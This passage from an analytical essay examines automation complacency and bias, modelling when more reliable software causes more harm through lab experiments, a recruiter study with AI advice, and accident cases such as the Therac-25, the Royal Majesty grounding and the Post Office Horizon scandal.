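The same aid therefore helped this kind of expert when it worked and harmed them when it didn't. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes this pattern with the lumberjack analogy, in which a taller tree falls harder. More automation improves routine work but, as in Endsley's automation conundrum, makes people less ready to step in. The analogy concerns how much of the work the machine does, not how reliably it does it, though designers tend to hand over more work to machines that work well.

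### Why practice does not remove complacency

Parasuraman and Manzey favour an explanation based on how people divide limited attention among their tasks. In the 1993 experiment, the manual tasks demanded constant action, and a participant who neglected the marker would see it drift off target at once. Neglecting the automated gauges usually had no visible result, because the automation usually dealt with the malfunction. Participants therefore had a reason to move attention from the gauges to the marker, and that reason grew stronger the longer nothing went visibly wrong.

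Putting a display where people can easily see it evidently does not ensure that they take in what it shows. In *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency* (1997), Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the automated display from the edge of the screen to the centre to test whether looking at it more often would help. Of the twelve participants, those whose automation had constant reliability still monitored it poorly.

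The attention account also explains why experience does not solve the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice cannot overcome it. Practice usually helps because people see the results of their mistakes and correct them, but someone who practises with a system that nearly always works seldom sees any result of having looked away. Long experience without failures may therefore improve an operator's other skills without making them better at noticing failures. Training that deliberately includes failures differs from ordinary practice because it shows operators the results of not paying attention.

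A real failure might do the same. Some researchers have proposed a *first-failure effect*, in which people handle a trusted system's first failure especially badly and later ones better, because the first made them more careful. If this effect were strong and lasting, it would limit the harm from over-reliance, because users would go back to checking a trusted program after one damaging failure.

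Some of the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey review found the effect and others did not. The 1993 experiment gives a reason to doubt it, since participants whose automation had constant reliability met many failures over two hours and still missed two thirds of them. People can learn from a failure only if they notice it, and even then they may relax again after the system has worked properly for a while.

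### Following wrong advice

Experiments on automation bias give people an aid that recommends or warns, and other information they could use to check it. Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues first observed the bias in pilots flying a simulator, and Skitka's group then found it in students doing a similar monitoring task. Alberdi and colleagues report that the students had been told the aid was not completely reliable but all their other instruments were. Many still followed the aid when it was wrong and the instruments contradicted it. Compared with people who had no aid, those with a reliable aid gave more correct responses, but those whose aid sometimes erred made more mistakes.

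A warning that the aid could fail was not enough. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. This is a problem for any organisation that relies on a second person to catch errors the first has accepted from a computer.

Alberdi and colleagues argue, based on their research in breast cancer screening, that it is often wrong to infer that these people trusted the aid too much. In screening, specialists examine X-ray images and decide which women to recall for further tests. A computer tool marks areas that might be cancerous so that the specialists do not overlook them. The tool is not supposed to offer a diagnosis, and its designers intended it never to cause anyone to miss a cancer.

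Earlier studies had found that, on average, the tool helped or made no difference. Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced some specialists' errors on some cases and increased some specialists' errors on others, which the averages did not show. Complacency could not account for the added errors, which could occur even among specialists who said they mistrusted the tool.

They suggest three ways this could happen. A specialist may stop searching an image after dealing with the marks. They may treat the absence of a mark as evidence that a suspicious area is harmless, although the tool was never meant to be used that way. Or they may become slightly less cautious about borderline cases, and wait for the tool to mark an area before recalling a woman they would otherwise have recalled at once.

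A cancer-detection tool can also worsen specialists' performance when they don't rely on it. Designers want a tool to miss as few cancers as possible, but a more sensitive tool usually marks more harmless areas too. Specialists spend time working out why each mark is there, which leaves them less time to search the rest of the image. They can therefore do worse even on cases that the tool marks correctly. Telling specialists to trust the tool less would not address this problem.

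### Whether looking less often is a mistake

An early study found no clear sign of complacency. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had people monitor simulated air traffic for two hours, with or without an aid that warned of conflicts. The aid failed once early in the session and once late. Overall, people with the aid detected conflicts about as well as those without it.

The usual reply is that these participants had only one task. The 1993 experiment supports this reply, because there too complacency disappeared when people only had to monitor. But the reply also narrows the claim considerably, since most of the laboratory evidence for complacency comes from people who were doing other tasks at the same time. A user who has nothing to do but check a program's output may check it well, however reliable the program has been.

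Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that missing a failure doesn't prove someone was complacent. Looking at a gauge takes time, so it makes sense to look less often at a system that seldom fails, and even someone who looks as often as is sensible will miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

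A simple example shows how much an operator can sensibly cut back on checking. Suppose each check costs $1 of working time, the system fails once in 200 hours, and a failure does $100 of damage for every hour it goes unnoticed. Checking every T hours costs 1/T dollars an hour. A failure goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so it does 50T dollars of damage, or T/4 dollars per hour of operation. The total hourly cost, 1/T + T/4, is lowest when the operator checks every 2 hours.

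Now suppose the system becomes a hundred times more reliable. The total is then 1/T + T/400, which is lowest when T is 20. The operator should check a tenth as often, so the average failure will do $1,000 of damage instead of $100. But failures are so much rarer that damage falls from 50 cents an hour to 5 cents. The limited conclusion is true of this operator but the strong one is not, and the operator is not over-relying on the system.

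If the good record also leads the employer to put more at stake, so that each hour of unnoticed failure does a hundred times as much damage, the best interval between checks goes back to two hours. An operator who still checks every twenty hours is then over-relying on the system.

According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, definitions of complacency generally require that a person monitors less often than some standard and that this leads to failures in performance. But researchers have often measured only whether people missed a failure or reacted too slowly, not how often they monitored.

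In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson did set a standard for how people should divide their attention. Their model scored different ways of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and they compared the best-scoring way with what people had done in an earlier experiment. Unlike in the example above, the best strategy in their model was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than people in the other conditions, which is consistent with complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time. If reliability had made them complacent, their monitoring should have become less efficient, so Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the participants' poor performance.

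Some evidence, however, suggests that people neglect the gauges without good reason. If they had a good reason, they should gain something, such as better performance on the manual tasks. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman looked for such a trade-off in their 1997 experiment and found no sign of one, though with twelve participants they could easily have missed a small gain. Still, people in the 1993 experiment whose automation varied in reliability detected 82% of failures while doing the same three tasks, so the people who detected 33% could probably have checked the gauges more often without doing much worse on the manual tasks.

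On balance, the experiments establish that busy people pay less attention to automation when it is steady. The evidence is much weaker that they pay too little attention, which they must do for this to count as over-reliance.

### Whether complacency is a real explanation

Some critics doubt that complacency explains anything. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used it as their main example of a *folk model*, an everyday idea that people mistake for a scientific one. They argued that folk models relabel a phenomenon instead of breaking it down into things researchers can measure, that no evidence could prove them wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover.

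Complacency can become a circular explanation. An investigator may say that an operator missed a failure because he was complacent, then use the missed failure as evidence that he was complacent. Alberdi and colleagues cite Moray's complaint that the word suggests the operators are at fault, when the problem often lies in how the automation was designed. An investigator who accepts complacency as the explanation may recommend a reminder to stay alert and leave the design as it was.

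Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered the critics in 2008. Citing a large body of experiments, they argued that researchers can measure situation awareness, mental workload and trust through behaviour, bodily signs and people's own ratings, separately from how well people perform. Complacency was not among the concepts they defended, so their reply supports that concept only indirectly.

The experiments provide better support for the concept of complacency. The attention account predicts that people will monitor well when monitoring is their only task, and the 1993 result could have contradicted this but did not. The controllers' eye movements also measure attention independently of whether they missed the conflict. Neither point answers the objection that the concept is applied too broadly, because investigators who read an accident report usually have no eye-movement data and do not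 know how often the operator should have looked.

Researchers still use the concept despite the criticism. Hollnagel and Dekker were still criticizing the field twenty years later in *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024), but *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, cites both the 1993 experiment and the 2010 review.

### The weak link with trust

The argument about trusted software assumes that a good record lowers people's attention by raising their trust. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* also attributes both complacency and automation bias to trusting the automation too much. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites evidence that people who trust a system more monitor it less effectively, but measured trust predicts poor monitoring only weakly, which suggests that trust is not the whole explanation.

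One reason may be that questionnaires measure trust badly. Another may be that many operators are in the same position as the overworked pharmacist. Alberdi and colleagues describe a suggestion by Wickens and Dixon that operators often know an aid is unreliable but depend on it anyway to save their attention for other work. This would fit the finding that competing tasks matter so much. If so, lowering people's opinion of a system may do little to improve their monitoring if their workload stays the same.

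It is unclear how far these results apply to very reliable systems, because laboratory automation fails far more often than the systems it represents. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites research finding that operators whose systems fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error and trust the system too much. If attention keeps falling as reliability rises, these operators will be less prepared for a failure than anyone in the 1993 experiment. However, they have alarms, colleagues and checklists that the participants lacked, and a pilot has a much stronger reason to watch the instruments than a volunteer at a personal computer.

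## When more reliable software causes more harm

A drop in attention does not necessarily mean that a system does more harm, because a more reliable system also gives people fewer failures to miss. A simple formula shows which effect is larger:

H = N × p × (1 − c) × L

H is the expected harm, N is the number of times people use the system, p is the chance that it fails on any one use, c is the chance that someone catches a failure in time to prevent the loss, and L is the average loss when nobody does. Suppose a payroll program makes 10,000 payments a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong, and a clerk catches four mistakes out of five. Two wrong payments get through, and if each costs $500, the expected harm is $1,000 a year.

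The strong conclusion, that H rises as p falls, holds only if the other three factors together grow by more than p shrinks.

Suppose people use a program a million times a year and catch 82% of its failures at first, but only 33% after an upgrade. These rates only illustrate the arithmetic, because they come from the 1993 flight simulation, which varied the consistency of the automation's reliability rather than its level.

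| Program | Uses | Failures | Share caught | Failures nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 million | 1,000 | 82% | 180 |
| Twice as reliable | 1 million | 500 | 33% | 335 |
| Ten times as reliable | 1 million | 100 | 33% | 67 |
| Ten times as reliable, ten times the use | 10 million | 1,000 | 33% | 670 |

An upgrade that makes the program twice as reliable nearly doubles the harm, but one that makes it ten times as reliable cuts the harm by almost two thirds, even though users now miss two failures out of three.

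### How much difference lost attention can make

In this example, the share of failures that nobody catches rises from 18% to 67%, which multiplies the average harm per failure by about 3.7. The upgrade therefore reduces total harm only if it cuts the number of failures by a factor of more than about 3.7. If users stopped checking altogether, they would miss every failure, and the multiplier would reach its maximum of 1/0.18, or about 5.6.

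Lost attention can multiply harm by at most 1/(1 − c), where c is the share of failures that people caught at the start. If N and L stay the same and the failure rate falls by a larger factor than this, harm falls however careless people become.

The limit is low where checks were already poor. If users caught only half of a program's failures, it is 2. If two nurses independently checked every dose from a hospital's dispensing system and caught 99.9% of its mistakes, the limit is 1,000, so the system would have to become a thousand times as reliable to make up for losing their checks entirely. The strong conclusion is therefore most plausible for systems that people used to check very well.

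Use and stakes have no such limit. In the last row of the table, the program is ten times as reliable as the original, but people also use it ten times as much, and it does 3.7 times as much harm. Raising L has the same effect, as when a bank lets the program handle payments ten times as large. Wolfe emphasizes this half of premise 3 when he writes that users give reliable software more and more responsibility.

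A rise in total harm from wider use can be misleading, however. Uncaught failures per million uses fell from 180 to 67. If people already did the other nine million jobs some other way, they presumably made mistakes too. Switching to the program reduced harm overall if the old method let through more than about 54 mistakes per million jobs, or one in 18,000. If the nine million jobs are new, the extra harm is real, and the question is whether the work is worth that harm.

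### Failures that do more harm the longer they last

The formula gives every uncaught failure a fixed loss, but the error in Wolfe's interest calculation grew until someone checked the figures. For failures of this kind, the loss depends on g, the harm done per day, and D, the number of days before someone notices:

H = N × p × g × D

Suppose a fault in a billing program costs a company $100 a day until staff notice it. The fault occurs twice a year and staff take a week to notice, so it costs $1,400 a year on average. The company then improves the program so that the fault occurs only once every two years, but staff now take 90 days to notice. The average cost rises to $4,500 a year, although the program has become four times as reliable.

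Here the damage from lost attention can exceed the limit of 1/(1 − c), because the delay in discovering an error can grow from a week to a year or longer. By Wolfe's figures, late discovery made the error at the bank about twelve times as large, so the program would have had to become more than twelve times as reliable to compensate. Harm can also grow faster than the delay, for example when a wrong figure feeds into other calculations. If harm grows with the square of the delay, a delay ten times as long does a hundred times as much damage.

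People also notice such failures late for reasons other than trust. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) discusses model drift, in which an AI system's performance changes over time and may decline. A radiologist can correct an error in one patient's report, but drift may become apparent only when someone compares results across many patients. Gaube and colleagues therefore want organisations to monitor combined results over days or weeks as well as individual outputs. For drift, D may depend less on how far radiologists trust the system than on whether the hospital has assigned someone to do this.

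### Failures that strike many users at once

Each failure can do more harm when many machines fail together. Suppose a company has a thousand computers and 20 technicians, and each repair takes 20 minutes. If the computers break down on different days, the company loses about 333 hours of computer time. If they all break down in the same minute, the technicians need almost 17 hours to repair them all, and the company loses 8,500 hours of computer time, about 25 times as much, even though each computer is just as reliable as before.

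The CrowdStrike update of July 2024 caused this kind of failure because it disabled machines all at once and staff had to repair them one by one. Delta's disruption lasted five days. Wolfe estimates on No Longer Set that the outage probably cost the world economy billions of dollars, but he does not show how he reached that figure.

If customers failed to check the software, they did so when they agreed to install updates without testing them first. Inattention after the update arrived had little to do with the harm, because a computer that won't start is obvious, and even customers who noticed at once were too late to prevent the damage.

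Software with a good record attracts more customers, so a single failure can affect more of them at once. If most airlines buy the same reliable product, one bug can ground most of them on the same day, leaving them unable to take each other's passengers. If they used several less reliable products, they might have more outages in total, but on different days. The single product could still do less harm on average over many years. Judging whether CrowdStrike's customers were worse off overall would also require an estimate of the attacks its quick updates prevented, which Wolfe does not give.

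### Automation that does more of the work

The formula shows what the strong conclusion requires, but we need evidence to know how much worse people cope when better automation fails. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) presents a meta-analysis that Wickens published with Linda Onnasch and two colleagues in 2014. It combined 18 experiments that each compared systems doing different amounts of the work. In medicine, for example, a program that points out abnormal symptoms does less of the work than one that also works out the diagnosis, and one that recommends a treatment does more than either.

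The researchers used rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1 and measure how consistently one thing rises with another. The more work the automation did, the better performance was while the automation worked properly (+0.51), and the worse performance was when it failed and people had to take over (−0.34). Both correlations were stronger (+0.68 and −0.90) in the six experiments comparing automation that supplied information with automation that helped choose what to do, though some of the six did not measure takeovers.

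An experiment with a simulated robotic arm shows how this can happen. Participants steered the arm by hand, followed an on-screen line showing the right path, or let an autopilot follow the line. They practised for several hours while the automation worked perfectly. On the last of seven trials, the automation had the wrong coordinates, so the path led into a table, and the warning of nearby hazards failed too. Wickens reports that the autopilot helped more than the line when the coordinates were right and did more harm when they were wrong. The line alone helped somewhat and did little harm.

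Experts may cope better than students, who were the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators on realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that weaknesses in the simulation and the measures limited what this result could show. The trade-off is therefore better established for novices in laboratories than for experienced operators at work.

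Even for novices, the meta-analysis does not establish that more reliable software causes more harm overall. It ranked systems by how much work they did, not by how reliable they were, and rank correlations show the direction of an effect but not its size. If breakdowns are rare enough, better performance the rest of the time may outweigh even a large loss during them.

Estimating c for a particular system requires watching people use it while it fails. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study that linked inaccurate AI to bad decisions by its users. The researchers want organisations to test people with AI when it performs well, moderately well and badly. If a hospital tested its doctors only with a program that was right 99% of the time, it would learn almost nothing from their average score about how they handled the other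 1%.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

An experiment with recruiters in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* comes closer to testing the strong conclusion because it varied how often the AI was right. The paper begins with a mathematical model of how a better AI could lead to worse decisions. In the model, a recruiter can either accept the AI's verdict on an applicant or study the application, which takes effort but always gives the right answer.

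Suppose the recruiter dislikes the effort of studying an application as much as a 10% chance of being wrong. If the AI leaves a 20% chance of error, the recruiter studies the application and makes no mistakes. If a better AI leaves a 5% chance, the recruiter accepts its answer and is wrong 5% of the time. A perfect AI brings mistakes back to zero. As the AI improves from useless to perfect, the accuracy of the final decisions falls and then recovers.

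The recruiter in this example has judged the AI correctly, and for the recruiter, the effort saved outweighs the added risk. More reliability can therefore lead to more mistakes even when nobody trusts the system too much. However, much of the harm from these mistakes falls on the employer and wrongly rejected applicants rather than the recruiter.

The model unrealistically assumes that studying an application always gives the right answer, so c starts at 1 and there is no limit on how much harm lost attention can do. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that in practice, effort improves accuracy without making it perfect. He argues that in this case accuracy could still dip as the AI improves, but a perfect AI would lead to better decisions than a useless one.

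He hired 181 professional recruiters to read 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters had an AI that was always right, some had one that was right about 85% of the time, some had one that was right about 75% of the time, and some had no AI. He told them how accurate their AI was, and they practised with feedback before the 32 decisions that counted.

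The recruiters put in less effort with the better AI. Those with no AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 85% AI spent about the same, while those with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer. Recruiters followed the 85% AI's advice about 74% of the time, compared with 53% for the 75% AI.

The effect on their decisions was much less clear. Recruiters made the right choice about 72% of the time without AI, 74% with the 85% accurate AI, 75% with the 75% accurate AI and 85% with the perfect AI. The gap between the two imperfect AIs could easily be chance. When Dell'Acqua also took account of how confident the recruiters were, those with the worse AI scored about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale. If the two AIs were equally helpful, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in twenty.

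Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better AI were less accurate, which is a stronger claim than these results support. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he has more confidence in the results on time and effort. He also points out that the instructions said one AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes", so the wording may have influenced the recruiters as much as the percentages did.

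### People who override good advice

Collins also objects that recruiters made the better AI's results worse. The AI alone would have been right on 85% of applications, but the recruiters who used it were right on only 74%. They went against its advice on about 26% of applications although it was wrong on only 15%, so they must have overridden correct advice on at least 11%. For the worse AI, the same calculation gives at least 22%.

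The harm formula leaves these mistakes out. If e is the chance that a person replaces a correct output with a wrong one, and such a mistake costs as much as an uncaught failure, the formula becomes:

H = N × [p × (1 − c) + (1 − p) × e] × L

Even a small e matters a great deal when a system is reliable. The original program in the table had 180 uncaught failures in a million uses. If users also replaced one correct output in a thousand with a wrong one, they would add about 999 mistakes. Checking less might then reduce harm, as long as it made users override fewer correct outputs. This risk is much lower when users can investigate before changing anything, as a bank clerk can after finding a discrepancy. A recruiter has only personal judgement to compare with the AI's.

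In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article for general readers, argues that this is now a bigger problem than blind trust. It cites *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance*, a 2025 IEEE journal paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey, and a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. According to the article, both show that when an AI is more accurate than a person, the two together often do worse than the AI alone.

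"Suboptimal" in the IEEE paper's title means worse than the AI could have done by itself. People still do better with the AI than without it, so the title doesn't support the strong conclusion. In one study that In-Mind cites, experienced radiologists diagnosed lung cancer correctly about 60% of the time and an AI about 80%. If radiologists using the AI reached 70%, they would make more mistakes than the AI alone but fewer than they made without it.

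The article suggests that people override good systems because they want to contribute, underestimate the AI's accuracy, and trust human judgement more. If so, they rely on the AI too little, which is the opposite of what premise 2 predicts. Someone who can't tell which outputs are wrong may accept some wrong ones and also reject correct ones.

### The aviation objection

Commercial aviation appears to contradict the strong conclusion. Over several decades, airlines have automated more and more of the work of flying, and flying has become much safer even though the number of flights has grown enormously. In the formula, N rose and c may have fallen as pilots did less of the flying, but the chance of a serious failure fell by enough to outweigh both changes. Harm therefore does not have to rise when people rely more on better systems.

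Automation can make crews less prepared for the accidents that still happen, even if those accidents are rare. Wickens lists the loss of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic and the 2013 Asiana crash at San Francisco among cases in which people could not cope when automation failed.

The safety record also does not show how much of the improvement came from automation. Engines, weather forecasts, pilot training and accident investigation improved over the same period, so flying might have become safer even if some automation had made it more dangerous. Airlines pay for two pilots in the cockpit and for regular practice in simulators, where instructors can make the automation fail. A bank that buys a program to calculate interest probably won't pay a second person to check the figures, and it probably won't plant errors in them to see whether anyone notices.

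## Earlier accidents with trusted software

An airline that pays for simulator practice keeps a safeguard that its automation rarely needs. If Premise 3 is right, many organisations will instead drop safeguards and explain warnings away after a long run without trouble. Experiments with volunteers at a screen can't test this, because the volunteers don't decide whether the machine has a backup. Accidents are better evidence, because investigators and courts have examined the decisions that manufacturers, a shipping line and a public body made beforehand.

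### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer with radiation. It aimed a beam of electrons at tumours near the surface. For deeper ones it used a beam about 100 times as strong, which struck a target and produced X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path, either magnets to spread the electrons or the target and a filter for X-rays. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong place, the patient received a massive overdose.

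The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. A normal single dose was about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), but several of the victims received an estimated 13,000 to 25,000. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. Leveson's later account, *Medical Devices*, notes that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so little is known about how the manufacturer wrote and tested the software.

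Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, made the Therac-25. Its previous machine, the Therac-20, had *interlocks*, independent devices that block dangerous actions regardless of the software's commands. The Therac-20's hardware could work without its computer, which only added convenience. For the Therac-25, AECL reused some of the Therac-20's software and used software for much of the protection that interlocks had provided. According to Leveson and Turner, this was becoming common, as companies decided that hardware backups weren't worth the expense or trusted software more than hardware.

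In March 1983, AECL analysed the safety of the Therac-25 using a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an accident to the failures that could cause it. Its engineers assigned probabilities to these failures and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. They left out residual software errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained that he meant hours of use. Even if no dangerous failure occurred in that time, the true rate could still have been as high as one every 900 hours, by the statistical rule of three (at 95% confidence).

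The Therac-25's software had at least two bugs that could cause an overdose. One depended on how fast the operator typed. Most treatments used X-rays, so operators sometimes typed "x" out of habit when they wanted "e" for electrons. They could move the cursor up, correct the letter, and press return to skip through the other fields. By then the computer might already be setting its magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds. *Therac-25*, a set of lecture slides by Witchel, explains that the program detected corrections only while it was setting the first magnet. If the operator made the correction after that but within the eight seconds, one part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the settings for X-rays. The program did not check that the two matched, and the screen showed the corrected prescription.

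This bug caused two overdoses at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler. On 21 March 1986, the machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54", and showed a dose far below the prescribed one. The real dose was so high that it had overloaded the machine's measuring instruments. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam struck the patient again as he was getting up to find help. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died five months later. The same operator treated the second patient three weeks after the first, and that patient died within a month.

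The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first of these accidents. By the rule of three, 500 patients without an overdose are compatible with a true overdose rate as high as about one in 170. The early months were also a poor guide to later risk, because the operator typed faster with experience and only fast editing triggered the bug.

The other bug was in a counter. Before treatment, the program ran a set-up test repeatedly and added one to the counter each time. If the counter was not zero, another part of the program checked the turntable's position. The counter was stored in one byte, which can hold only numbers from 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it went back to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on at full energy with the turntable still in the position for lining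 up the patient with an ordinary light, where nothing would spread or weaken the beam. This caused the last of the six overdoses, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. A tester who pressed the button at 100 random moments would have had about a two-in-three chance of never hitting a 256th pass.

### Why the older machine hurt nobody

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, wondered whether the Therac-20 had the same problem. Whenever a new class of students started using his machine, its fuses blew and its breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. The trouble then stopped for months. He found that the students edited prescriptions in unusual ways, which triggered the data-entry bug. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the bug was only a nuisance.

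The Therac-20's clean record therefore depended on both its software and its interlocks. It was no evidence of how safely the software would work without the interlocks, which AECL left out of the Therac-25. AECL may not have considered the record at all, since its quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines.

The two machines are good evidence for the limited conclusion, because the same bug blew fuses in a machine that did not depend on its software for safety and killed people in one that did. They don't support the strong conclusion, because nothing suggests that the Therac-25's software was more reliable. In terms of the harm formula, removing the interlocks lowered c, the chance of catching a failure in time, and that was enough to raise total harm without any fall in p.

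### Warnings that AECL explained away

The first victim of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, a woman in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her. The technician replied that this was not possible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL, the manufacturer, whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam, and AECL's engineers answered three days later that it couldn't.

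After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL could not reproduce the problem and blamed a switch that sensed the turntable's position. It redesigned this part and claimed that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times, although it admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it couldn't be sure of the cause. Canada's radiation authority asked AECL to add an independent interlock to the turntable, but AECL did not do so at the time.

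A patient in Yakima developed striped burns in December 1985, more than a year before the second accident there. The staff learned that she slept with a heating pad and X-rayed it, but its wires didn't match the stripes. AECL sent the hospital two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not have caused the injury, and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. It gave much the same answer after the first Tyler accident, and its engineers suggested an electrical fault. After the second, Tyler's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce the Malfunction 54 error at will. AECL's engineer couldn't reproduce it until Hager told him he had to type quickly.

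The best evidence that trust led anyone to dismiss a warning comes from Yakima rather than AECL, because someone there gave trust as the reason and it doesn't have to be inferred from the outcome. The physicist at Yakima later wrote that the new safety devices and the claimed 100,000-fold improvement had kept the staff from believing that the patient received an overdose. But their trust was based on a manufacturer's calculation rather than years of good performance.

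AECL's behaviour is harder to interpret. Its engineers may have sincerely trusted the machine, but the company was also facing a lawsuit and had no procedure for following up reports of accidents. Hager said AECL told him it knew of no overexposures by the Therac-25. Trust can't explain that answer, because AECL already knew about the Hamilton accident.

Premise 2 also needs a change to fit the operators. *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a summary of Leveson's analysis, calls the software highly reliable because it worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. But the machine stopped constantly, and a therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operators had learned that the machine's failures were harmless, not that they were rare. The Tyler operator had also understood from her training that an overdose was virtually impossible. Wolfe's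 paradox describes the hospital physicists better than the operators.

The industry as a whole fits premise 2 well. A medical physicist quoted in the same summary thought an "excellent record" had made people complacent about accelerators, and said "we have been spoiled by this success." Many of the machines behind this record relied on hardware for safety.

Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, found that thirty years after the accidents, engineers were still replacing hardware backups and interlocks with software, and that software often controlled the hardware backups they kept. The Therac-25 is an odd choice as the standard example of a software accident, because she blames nearly all such accidents on flawed requirements, and Leveson and Turner called the Therac-25 unusual because its accidents involved coding errors.

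### The *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground on a voyage from Bermuda to Boston, though no coding error is known to have been involved. It left Bermuda on 9 June 1995 with about 1,500 people aboard. Within about an hour, the cable to its GPS aerial came loose. The receiver lost its satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without allowing for wind and currents. It gave a brief alarm and showed two small abbreviations on its display. The autopilot kept steering by the estimate as though it came from satellites, because its designers had not made it check whether the receiver had marked the position as invalid.

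The ship ran aground near Nantucket about 34 hours after leaving port, roughly 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

In its 1997 report, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, listed the officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge first among the probable causes. The officers had recorded the ship's position every hour, but from the same GPS receiver. They didn't compare its readings with those from Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system on the ship. When the ship should have been passing a buoy, the second officer told the captain he had seen it, although he had not.

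As Moray and Inagaki argued, missing a failure doesn't prove complacency, but here it is fairly easy to say how often the officers should have checked. Comparing the two systems would have taken about a minute each hour. If the error grew evenly, a comparison after 24 hours would have shown a gap of about 12 miles. With so many passengers aboard and shoals ahead, the check was worth making even if the GPS had worked perfectly for years.

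The case supports premise 2, because the equipment had worked well since the ship entered service in 1992. It supports premise 1 only if "bugs" includes a flaw in how two products work together. As for premise 3, nobody had removed the safeguard from the bridge, but the officers had stopped making good use of it. The Board also blamed the cruise line for not training the officers properly in the automation, so they probably relied on the system partly because they didn't understand it, as well as because they trusted it.

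### The Post Office's Horizon system

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, who ran branches under contract, were personally liable for any money the system showed as missing. Faults in Horizon caused it to report shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters for theft and false accounting.

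A public inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports that the inquiry found about 1,000 people had been wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, and a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result of the scandal. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that 236 people went to prison. In 2024 Parliament passed legislation overturning about 900 of the convictions.

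Horizon had bugs, but it is a poor example of premise 2. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, found that a number of senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version could make errors. Fujitsu employees knew about its bugs too. People who call a system accurate when they know it is faulty are misleading those who over-rely on it, rather than over-relying on it themselves. Flinders's *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* describes an earlier Post Office program, Capture, which branches used in the 1990s. Forensic investigators found a "reasonable likelihood" that Capture had also caused shortfalls for which the Post Office blamed its users.

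Some managers may have believed in Horizon. Paula Vennells, a former chief executive, told the inquiry that she had been "too trusting". The Post Office removed a safeguard, as premise 3 predicts, when it dismissed the independent investigators Second Sight in 2015. But Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reported that it also spent more than £100 million trying to stop sub-postmasters from proving that Horizon was at fault. An organisation that simply trusted its software would have had less reason to do either. Sir Wyn has left his conclusions about blame for a later volume. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported that this volume could not appear before September 2026 and would probably be later.

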